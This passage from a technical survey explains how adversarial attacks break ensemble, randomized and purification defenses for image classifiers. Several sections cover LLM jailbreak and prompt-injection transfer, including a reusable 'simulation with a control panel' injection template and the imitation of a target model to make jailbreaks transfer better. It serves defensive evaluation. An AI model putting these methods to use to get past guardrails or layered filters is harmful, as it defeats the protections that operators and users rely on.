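In the table, attacks on either of the first two detectors nearly always fool Feinman's, so Feinman's adds little to the combination, but attacks built against Feinman's seldom fool the others. He et al. say combining the detectors helped so little because attacks transfer between them. Even the 18% in the bottom row offers no real protection, because it counts attacks that fooled a second detector without being designed to, and an attacker who knows about all three can target them all.

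### Training the members to differ

If ensemble members fail together because they are similar, a designer can try to make them different. In 2019, Pang and colleagues trained members to differ in the probabilities they gave to labels other than their top choice. Given a picture of a cat, every member should predict "cat", but one might rank "dog" second and another "frog". The method removed the leading class from each member's list of probabilities and scaled the rest to a vector of unit length. The training objective then rewarded the volume that these vectors span, which is zero if two of them point the same way. Pang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 for their strongest ensemble, at a perturbation bound of 0.01, or between two and three color levels.

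Tramèr and colleagues found two oddities in the original results. At a bound of 0.02, the ensemble appeared to beat a leading adversarially trained model, 30.4% to 27.8%. PGD, which starts at a random point, also did worse than an otherwise identical attack that starts at the original image. Both results suggested that the attacks had stopped too early. The original evaluation used ten steps, each a tenth of the bound, so a pixel value that started at one edge of its allowed range could get only halfway to the other edge. This probably explains why random starting points made the attack weaker.

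Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 steps to 10%, where it stayed however long the attack ran. Three attempts per image brought it to 7%. For the remaining images Tramèr and colleagues switched to an attack that works from the other direction. It starts at a heavily distorted image that the ensemble already mislabels, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels toward the original. That left 5%, and a few repetitions left 0%. They needed no new technique and no special trick for ensembles. (They also broke EMPIR and an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, which come up later with attacks on the aggregator.)

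A defender wants members with different weaknesses, and disagreement about second choices turned out to be a poor proxy for that. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained three members by Pang's method and found that 60% to 70% of the attacks on one member also fooled another. Their own method targets this overlap, relying on the theory that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. DVERGE takes a picture of, say, a truck and alters it slightly until one member's internal activity resembles its response to a frog. The picture still looks like a truck to people. DVERGE then trains the other members to label it "truck", so they learn not to rely on the patterns that misled the first.

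Yang and colleagues found that this reduced transfer between the three members to between 3% and 6%. The next table gives the accuracy they measured for eight-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255.

| Training | No attack | Attack built on ordinary ensembles | Attack built on ensembles trained the same way | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | – | 0% |
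| Pang's method | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | – | 48.9% |

DVERGE helps against an attacker who can't see the weights, but the benefit is halved if the attacker knows the training method and makes a copy, and mostly disappears if the attacker has the weights. At this bound, attacks on one member of the three-member version almost never worked on another, yet its white-box accuracy was only 2.2%. Low transfer means only that an attack on one member seldom works on the others by chance, so a single image can still fool them all.

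Low transfer was also hard to achieve reliably. In one five-member ensemble trained with larger alterations, 79% of the attacks on one member also fooled one other member, and Yang and colleagues could not explain why.

*TRS* (2021) partly explains what diversity training has to do. If the loss gradients of two members are at right angles, a small step that raises the first member's loss leaves the second's about the same, which looks like independence. But gradients change as the image changes, and a few steps later the two may point the same way. The paper proves bounds on transfer that depend on both the similarity of the gradients and their smoothness, meaning how slowly each gradient changes. When training penalized only similarity, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation bound of 0.01. Adding a smoothness term raised accuracy to 50.5%, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE. At 0.02, the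 figures were 15.1% and 10.5%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, eight adversarially trained members kept 60.8% at that bound, so making each member more robust still helped more than making the members different.

Some ensembles look far more robust than this until they face an attack tailored to them. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of each of three classifiers and had the system pick one of the three at random for each query. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of automated attacks, but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. The denoising networks masked the gradients, and the random switching defeated the black-box attacks that can get around such masking in a single model.

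### What a vote needs

A majority vote works because its members' errors cancel out. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives two conditions for this, both of which an attacker can undermine: each member must be right more than half the time, and the members' errors must be uncorrelated.

Take ten members and an attack that fools each with probability 0.2. If they fail independently, the chance that six or more give the wrong answer is

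$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{10-k}\approx 0.006.$$

Now suppose that the attack depends on one flaw that all ten members share, so that on any given input it fools either all of them or none. The vote then fails 20% of the time, just as each member does. The vote can also do worse than its members. A wrong majority needs only six of them, so an attacker who fools exactly six at a time, and varies which six, could make the vote fail on a third of inputs while each member still fails on only 20%. According to the textbook, a majority vote errs at most twice as often as its average member.

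| How the members fail | Chance of fooling each member | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| With a correlation of 0.5 | 0.2 | 16% |
| All together or not at all | 0.2 | 20% |
| Exactly six at a time | 0.2 | 33% |
| Independently | 0.7 | 85% |

The 16% comes from a model of correlated voters in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading advice from language models. The model draws each input's failure probability $\pi$ from a beta distribution, and for a given $\pi$ the members fail independently. A correlation of 0.5 is enough to raise the ensemble's failure rate most of the way from 0.6% to 20%.

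In the last row, the members' failures are uncorrelated. The attacker has found inputs that fool each member with probability 0.7, so the vote fails more often than a single member would, as it does for SmoothLLM when most copies fail. The summed loss against specialists+1 worked this way, raising every relevant member's chance of failure at the same time, whether or not they already shared weaknesses.

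Adding members does little once errors are correlated. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the average of $N$ votes with pairwise correlation $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big).$$

If the votes were independent, the last factor would be 1, so $N$ correlated members are equivalent to $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At $\rho=0.5$, ten members are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand to just under two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for panels of LLM judges.

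Correlation between members also limits how far voting can reduce the error rate. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), each member has a hidden score that determines whether it errs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between these scores. If each member is wrong with probability $e$ (below one half), the error rate of a majority vote approaches $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(e)/\sqrt{\rho}\big)$ as the number of voters grows, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $e=0.2$ and $\rho=0.5$, this limit is about 12%.

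*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if more than half of an ensemble's members keep the right answer under every allowed change to an input, the vote keeps it too. This guarantee requires a majority of robust members, which designers of ensembles usually hope to do without, and it holds whether or not the members are diverse.

### One language model, several tries

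Multi-sample defenses for language models get their members from repeated runs on one prompt, runs on altered copies of that prompt, or different models. How much the members have in common depends on which of these the defense uses.

Repeated runs use the same model and prompt and differ only in the random choice of words. Like SmoothLLM's copies, they are independent once the attacker has fixed the prompt, so the beta model describes this case almost exactly, with $\pi$ as the strength of the attack.

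Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured a quantity very close to $\pi$. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts, and drew ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open models. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. They call the average of the ten scores the jailbreak's strength, and the highest score its success. A jailbreak that works once in ten tries therefore counts as successful, but it would lose nearly every majority vote. Repeated sampling can remove such weak jailbreaks, so its value depends on how many attacks are weak.

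*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of late 2025. When the researchers reran a selection of the successful attacks on the models those attacks had originally beaten, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A rerun rate of 50% can mean that every attack works half the time, or that half the attacks always work and the rest succeeded once by luck. A vote over many samples would reliably stop the lucky attacks in the second case, but it wouldn't stop the ones that always work, and in the first case it wouldn't reliably stop any.

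Altered copies of a prompt also share the same model and whatever part of the attack survives the alteration. Almost nothing of a gibberish suffix may survive, but a readable story can remain almost intact. Whatever survives can make every copy fail for the same reason.

A designer could measure how correlated the errors are by running each attack through, say, a hundred altered copies and counting how many it beats. If the counts vary between attacks much more than a binomial distribution predicts, some attacks beat nearly every copy and the rest beat hardly any. The errors are then strongly correlated, and going from five copies to fifty would change little.

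### Different models with the same mistakes

Different models have different weights, so a vote among them is the closest match to an image ensemble. But their ordinary mistakes often overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

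When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing an ensemble's members with more accurate models will therefore tend to make their remaining errors more alike. In one odd case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

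Tests from late 2026 also found that different language models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. *Unanimously Bullish* compared trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so by the formula above the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for independent models of the same accuracy. These figures imply that a single model was right about 60% of the time, so voting did not improve accuracy.

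Nobody designed these questions to cause mistakes, so the results don't give a failure rate under attack. Models could agree about obscure points of law and still differ in what makes them obey an injected instruction. Kim and colleagues' 60% concerns which wrong answer two models choose, which matters for a vote among several labels, like the one in SecInfer. A vote between refusing and complying has only one wrong answer, so the relevant number is how often the members fail on the same prompt.

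Judge models have a version of this problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. As a result, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. A judge used to guard a closely related model may well miss the same things that model does.

### Attacks that transfer between language models

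Jailbreaks transfer between models less regularly than attacks on image classifiers do. Angell and colleagues cite two failures from 2024. Meade and colleagues found that supposedly universal adversarial suffixes were not universal, and Schaeffer and colleagues failed to find image jailbreaks that transfer between vision-language models.

To explain when transfer happens, Angell and colleagues compared how models represent harmless text. They fed 10,000 ordinary instructions to each model and, for each instruction, recorded the 100 others with the closest internal representations. They measured the similarity of two models as the share of these neighbors the models had in common. Across all 380 ordered pairs of models, a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on the other when the two were similar. This relationship was never weak for highly similar pairs, but it varied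 widely among dissimilar ones. A defender who chooses dissimilar members may therefore get low transfer, but it is not guaranteed.

An attacker can also make one model more similar to another. Angell and colleagues trained one open model to imitate another's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one pair, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks built on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated, even though the training included none of that model's replies to harmful requests. This method is the text counterpart of training a copy of a DVERGE ensemble, and it requires only ordinary access to a chatbot.

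Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition that gives the best evidence on transfer among stronger models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more, and transfer was as lopsided as it was among He and colleagues' three detectors. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues also released 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on none of the closed models.

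If the models failed independently, an attack that had beaten Opus 4.5 would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro about 8.5% of the time, the same rate as any other attempt. The actual rate was at least five times that. Part of the difference arises because the 8.5% includes attempts by contestants who never succeeded, and because contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. But the failures also have a shared cause. One template, which describes the situation to the model as a simulation with a control panel, appeared in 63 nearly identical attacks that together beat nine models in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

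*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which attacks on robust models transferred well to weaker ones. Models from the same provider, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 or Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, also shared weaknesses.

Because of this asymmetry, a majority vote among Opus 4.5 and two of the more vulnerable models would be easier to beat than Opus 4.5 alone. The attacker would only need to fool the two vulnerable models, since they form a majority, and an attack developed on one would often fool the other.

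### The case for layers

Defenders of combined safeguards can reply that a defense is useful if it makes attacks harder, even if it can be broken. By this standard, He and colleagues' results are less bleak than they look, since the attacker needed 60% to 80% more distortion against two of the three combinations. The increase hardly matters for images, because the larger change is still invisible. A similar increase in difficulty might matter more for a chatbot or an agent, because the attacker would need more attempts and time and would run a greater risk of losing an account.

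Layered safeguards also use a stricter rule than a vote. A filter on the prompt, the model's own training and a filter on the reply can each block a request, so an attack has to get past all of them. In the earlier example, an attack fools each of ten members with probability 0.7. If they fail independently, a majority vote lets the attack through 85% of the time, but ten layers with the same failure rate let it through only 2.8% of the time. More layers also cause more false alarms. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, ten independent layers block nearly 10%.

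The layers' errors will be correlated too, and the competition figures give a rough idea of how much protection that removes. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, an attacker needs about 200 attempts to beat Opus 4.5 once. Adding a second safeguard that lets through 8.5% of attacks would raise that to about 2,350 if the two failed independently. If the second safeguard instead let through 44% of the attacks that beat the first, the lowest transfer rate from Opus 4.5 to any other model, the attacker would need about 450. The second layer is worth having because it more than doubles the attempts needed, but assuming independence would lead us to expect almost a twelvefold increase.

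Tests of combined safeguards mostly find some benefit, as the 2025 study of jailbreak defenses discussed earlier did. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that committees of models have made LLM judges more robust to prompt injection, but notes that the models can't be fully independent because their training data overlaps. These gains are most credible against attackers who don't adapt to the whole stack. Nasr and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks on stacked guardrails, which the section on searching for robust attack text discusses.

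Secrecy also helps. DVERGE kept 65% accuracy against attacks built on ordinary ensembles, while an ordinary ensemble kept none. Companies that host a model for users also hide its weights. But the attackers in that test could not query the ensemble, whereas someone attacking a hosted chatbot can send it prompts, see which ones fail, and train another model to imitate its replies.

How much a layer of defense adds depends mainly on whether it fails for the same reasons as the others. Angell and colleagues recommend but did not test classifiers outside the model, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which red-teamers attacked for thousands of hours. One advantage of such a filter is that it can check the model's reply, so an attacker has to find a prompt that makes the model produce harmful content in a form that the filter doesn't recognize but that is still useful. Attackers faced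 no comparable difficulty with the image detectors, because any input that produces the wrong label is equally useful to them.

A language model used as a filter may still share weaknesses with the model it guards. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering its actions. If an email assistant has no permission to delete messages, an injected instruction to delete them fails even when it fools every model in the system.

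## Averaging over randomness to break randomized and input-transforming image defenses

An attacker can optimize against every member of a fixed ensemble at once, so many defenses make a random choice for each query, such as how to resize the image or which neurons to switch off. SmoothLLM similarly chooses at random which characters to change. Each possible choice acts as a separate ensemble member. The attacker can't tell which choice the defense will make, but can look for one image that works against most of them.

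### Expectation over transformation

Let $f_r$ be the classifier after it has made the random choice $r$. An ordinary PGD step follows the gradient for one draw of $r$, but the next query uses a different draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which dates from 2017, raises the average loss over all the choices instead:

$$\max_{x'\in B}\ \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x'),y)\big].$$

An average is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. As long as the probabilities of the choices don't depend on the image, the gradient of the average loss is therefore the average of the individual gradients, and the attacker can estimate it from $k$ random draws:

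$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_r[L(f_r(x'),y)] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_{x'}L(f_r(x'),y)] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_{x'}L(f_{r_i}(x'),y).$$

The rest of the attack is ordinary PGD, with new draws at every step.

Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is +3 under half of the defense's random choices and −1 under the other half. The average is +1, so the attacker should raise the value, but a single draw gives the wrong sign half the time. Averaging ten draws cuts this to 5.5%, and averaging 40 cuts it to about 0.03%. The typical error of an average over $k$ draws shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, however many possible choices there are.

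### Transformations without a usable gradient

EOT needs a gradient for each draw, and some transformations have none. The rounding defense described earlier is one example, and JPEG compression, which also rounds, is another. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this. Write the defended system as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the transformation. Since $g$ should leave a normal image looking much the same, $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can treat its derivative as that of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

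$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

In practice, the attacker runs the real transformation, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and applies that gradient to the original image.

With sixteen levels, the rounding defense maps a pixel value of 100 to 102. The output stays at 102 as the attacker lowers the value, then drops to 85 when the value reaches 93. The true gradient is zero until then, so it gives the attack no direction to follow. The BPDA gradient still points toward lower values, so the attack takes the seven small steps and lowers the classifier's input by 17.

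Athalye and colleagues stress that the stand-in should be used only in the backward pass. When they also used it in the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and useless against another. BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because its gradients are approximate.

The stand-in can be something other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defense, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for a brighter pixel. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. The defense's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% when combined with adversarial training, and their attack cut this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%.

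If a transformation is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker needs both methods. BPDA alone follows one draw that the system won't repeat, and EOT alone averages gradients that are all zero. Together they give

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_z L(f(z),y)\,\big|_{z=g_{r_i}(x')}.$$

### Five broken defenses

Athalye and colleagues broke the first three defenses in the table in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues broke the other two in 2020.

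| Defense | What it does | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Over 60% for the strongest versions | 0% |
| Xie and colleagues' random resizing | Resizes the image and pads it with zeros | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | Tested only with a one-step attack | 0% |
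| Mixup Inference | Blends the image with random other images | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |

Guo and colleagues proposed five transformations for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. EOT was enough to break random cropping, and BPDA with the identity was enough to break JPEG compression and a reduced number of color levels. The other two transformations required both methods. One deletes random pixels and fills them in smoothly, and the other rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images. Guo and colleagues had failed to break their own defense with white-box attacks and thought that hiding the random choices was "particularly crucial". Athalye and colleagues made the classifier always output the label they chose, using the smallest perturbation Guo and colleagues had considered.

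Xie and colleagues' defense enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and pads it to 331 pixels at a random position, which gives 12,528 possible combinations. They tried an attack on a small fixed set of these and dismissed an attack on more as "computationally impossible". Their attack overfitted to the fixed set and worked less well on other combinations. But an attacker can estimate the average over all combinations from a sample. Athalye and colleagues did this with EOT and reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

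Stochastic activation pruning randomly drops neurons inside the network. It is more likely to keep neurons with large outputs, and it scales up the ones it keeps. Averaging gradients over ten random draws per attack step reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation bound of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Because the pruning probabilities depend on the image, the average of the gradients only approximates the gradient of the average, but the approximation was evidently good enough for the attack to work.

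Mixup Inference makes 15 blends, each 60% the user's image and 40% a random image with a different predicted label, and averages the network's outputs. Its designers tested an adaptive attack that ran PGD several times and averaged the final perturbations. Each run followed poor gradients, so the averaged perturbation was poor too. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged within each PGD step, computing the gradient through 15 fresh blends. They note that this didn't require EOT, because the defense already takes an average that the attacker can differentiate. Their attack reduced accuracy to nearly 42.5%, the same network's accuracy under attack without blending, so the defense added almost no robustness.

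ME-Net's designers had tested it with BPDA, but with only one random draw per step. They restarted the attack many times, which doesn't help if every run follows unreliable gradients. With 40 draws per step, accuracy fell from 35% to 15%. Accuracy for a version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, while adversarial training alone kept more than 40% on the same type of network. The designers had trained this version on attacks without EOT, which were probably too weak. The remaining 15% seems to come mostly from the classifier, which training on damaged images had apparently made slightly robust. Even with the random step removed, Tramèr and colleagues could not get the network's accuracy below 10%.

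### Poor stand-ins and noisy gradients

By 2020, most evaluations of randomized defenses included EOT, and often BPDA. Both methods estimate gradients, and a bad estimate can make a weak defense look strong.

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies image transformations chosen at random from dozens, in random order. The 2019 paper reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defenses. Its evaluation used BPDA with a small neural network trained to imitate each transformation. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) rebuilt the defense and compared ways of getting the gradients on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation bound of 16/255. All the attacks in the table used EOT, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

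| Version of BaRT | No attack | Learned stand-ins | Identity stand-in | Exact gradients where available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 transformations, some non-differentiable | 88.1% | 52.3% | 36.5% | 25.2% |
| 21 transformations, all differentiable | 87.4% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 26.1% |

The learned stand-ins did worse than no stand-in. One reason is that each pixel in a stand-in's output could depend only on input pixels up to about 11 pixels away, while a random crop moves parts of a 224-pixel-wide image much farther. The stand-ins' errors also build up when several transformations are applied in sequence.

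Sitawarin and colleagues then designed the strongest defense of this type they could find, using only differentiable transformations so that every gradient was exact. It kept 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette under standard EOT but only 6.3% under their own attack. Standard EOT did poorly because its gradient estimates were noisy. In a simplified setting, the error after $T$ steps is on the order of $1/T + \sigma/\sqrt{T}$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the gradient varies between draws. The second term shrinks slowly, so when the gradient varies widely, a run of ordinary length stops far from the best attack.

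They made three changes to reduce the noise or its effect:

- **The loss.** Standard EOT computes the cross-entropy loss for each draw and averages the results. Draws that the network labels correctly with high confidence then contribute almost no gradient. The new attack averages the network's raw scores first, and raises the highest wrong score relative to the correct one.
- **The gradient inside the network.** The attack gives more weight to the network's shortcut connections, a method that helps attacks transfer between models. Each draw behaves like a slightly different model, so an attack has to transfer from the draws it has seen to new ones.
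- **The optimizer.** The attack uses momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step. This averages over draws from many steps, at no extra cost.

The optimizer without the new loss reduced accuracy to 23%, and the first two changes without momentum reduced it to 51%. Reaching 6.3% required all three changes, and the attack still needed more than a thousand steps to level off. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 33.8% under standard EOT and 29.9% under the new attack, so standard EOT doesn't always greatly overestimate robustness. On both datasets, adversarial training without randomness was more robust, at 37.1% on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10.

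AutoAttack left the Imagenette defense with 85.5% accuracy, even with EOT averaging over ten random draws. The attack normally stops working on an image after the first wrong label. That is sound for a deterministic classifier, but a randomized one may have given the wrong label only because of a lucky draw.

More draws may not help if the loss surface is rough. EOT estimates the gradient at one exact image, and the gradient may point elsewhere just a few thousandths of a pixel level away. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, therefore also averaged over nearby images. They added Gaussian noise $\eta$ to the current image and followed the gradient of $\mathbb{E}_\eta[L(f(x'+\eta),y)]$, the same kind of average that the randomized smoothing defense uses to obtain certificates. Against one defense with random weights,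 100 steps of PGD left 58.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the smoothed version left 37.6%. Smoothing also reduced accuracy under attack from 48.2% to 30.7% for k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that has no randomness but produces abrupt jumps in its output.

### When the best average fools nobody

Some defenses keep a few trained networks and pick one at random for each query, which takes no more computation than running a single network. With only two or three networks, an attacker can easily compute the average loss exactly, so the random choice adds no noise to the attack. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that following the gradient of this average can fail to find an attack even when one exists.

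An example with two linear classifiers, A and B, shows the problem. Suppose the system picks each half the time, and an attacker can change two pixel values by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, as long as the length of the change, $\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2}$, is at most 1. A gives the wrong label if $\delta_1 > 0.8$, and B does if $\delta_2 > 0.8$. No allowed change fools both, because that would take a length of more than 1.13. But the change (1, 0) fools A, which cuts the system's accuracy to 50%.

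The usual loss for each member is $\log(1+e^{\delta_i-0.8})$. At (1, 0), the average loss is 0.58. The average reaches its maximum of 0.65 at about (0.71, 0.71), where both members are still right. An attacker who maximizes the average loss perfectly ends up there and concludes that the system is completely robust.

Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that, with linear members, each step of the averaged attack is the same as a step against a single "auxiliary" classifier whose weights blend the members' weights. The system never uses this classifier, and an image close to fooling it may not fool any real member. Extra computation does not fix this. In their tests on neural networks, ten random restarts raised the average loss, as they must, but the ensemble's measured accuracy also rose slightly, from 61.1% to 63.0%.

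Their own attack, called ARC, goes through the members one at a time:

1. Start with the member that the system picks most often, and find the shortest route to an image it mislabels.
2. For each further member, add enough of its own shortest route to fool it, if it is within reach, and rescale the result to fit the bound.
3. Keep the new change unless it raises the system's expected accuracy.

In the example, ARC finds the 50% attack in its first step by fooling A. For linear classifiers with two labels, ARC provably finds an attack if one exists and all the members initially classify the image correctly, though it may not find the best one. For neural networks, it approximates each member as linear near the current image and repeats the procedure in small steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so the evidence that ARC works on them is experimental.

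The main target was a 2020 defense by Pinot and colleagues, which trains one robust network and then a second one on the attacks that fool the first. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 bound, the averaged attack left a two-member ensemble with 61.1% accuracy, and ARC left it with 40.7%. The robust member alone did better, at 45.7%. A simple calculation could have shown that the 61.1% figure was too high. The system used the robust member about 90% of the time, and PGD fools that member on 54.3% of images. An attacker who ignored the second member would therefore cause errors on at least 49% of queries, so the true accuracy was at most 51%.

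ARC was also effective against ensembles trained for diversity. A system that chose randomly among three DVERGE members had 43.4% accuracy under the averaged attack and 14.9% under ARC. Training members to have gradients that point in different directions may weaken the averaged attack, because those gradients partly cancel when the attacker adds them.

Random selection can still help a little. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when it does for two members. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the members' error rates under attack, and let $p$ be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either member but not both with the same change. Random selection beats the better member only if $p > |\eta_1-\eta_2|$. The best policy is then to choose each half the time, which gives an error rate of

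$$\frac{\eta_1+\eta_2-p}{2}.$$

If both members fail on 55% of images and $p$ is 10%, the error rate falls to 50%. It is hard to make $p$ large because attacks transfer. The defense by Pinot and colleagues also had very unequal members, since an attacker could fool the second on every image.

The 2023 paper used these results to train members that are all robust. Against ARC, four of them reached 52.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.7% for one adversarially trained network of the same type. A conventional ensemble that ran four networks and combined their outputs reached almost exactly the same accuracy with four times the computation. Four networks given ordinary adversarial training without coordination reached 51.4%, so most of the benefit came from having several robust members.

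### Purification with diffusion models

Another approach is to clean the image before classifying it. PixelDefend (2018) used a generative model to move each image to a more probable one nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought that computing gradients through the long cleaning process was impractical. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and reduced accuracy to 9%.

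Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure, from 2022, first adds enough noise to an image to mask an adversarial change. A diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models (2025)* says DiffPure's designers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That would put it close to the best adversarially trained models, without retraining the classifier.

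DiffPure is randomized, so an attacker needs EOT, and every draw needs a gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps. The standard way to compute this gradient stores the intermediate results of every step, which can take more memory than a GPU has. DiffPure's designers approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which needs little memory. Others shortened the chain or used BPDA.

The measured accuracy of diffusion-based purification defenses fell as attacks used better gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that plain PGD with EOT was stronger than AutoAttack against these defenses. In *ADBM* (2024), an attack with full gradients and many EOT draws reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) provides the most direct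 comparison. Its method stores only the image at each denoising step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. This gives exact gradients in about twice the time, with memory use that stays roughly constant as the chain gets longer.

Du and colleagues' table below compares BPDA with exact gradients at the 8/255 bound. Both attacks took 100 steps with 20 EOT draws each, and they scored each image by averaging 50 fresh purifications.

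| Purifier | No attack | BPDA with EOT | Exact gradients with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | About 93% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Diffusion model with discrete steps | About 91% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based model, 1,500 steps | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |

The third purifier repeatedly adjusts the image toward ones to which its model assigns a higher probability. Its designers had reported 54.9% in 2021, also with BPDA and EOT, so the published figure was roughly nine times too high for about five years.

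BPDA had worked well on PixelDefend but failed on DiffPure. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) helps explain why by comparing what different purifiers do to clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression leave an image nearly unchanged, so the identity function approximates them well. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, and the identity poorly approximates how they respond to a small change in the input.

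Some recent defenses still rely on BPDA for their main comparisons. *PurSAMERE* (2026), for example, reports 69.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a BPDA attack, compared with 39.16% for the best earlier method. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely BPDA's differentiable approximation matches the purifier. DiffPure would look even better under the same kind of attack.

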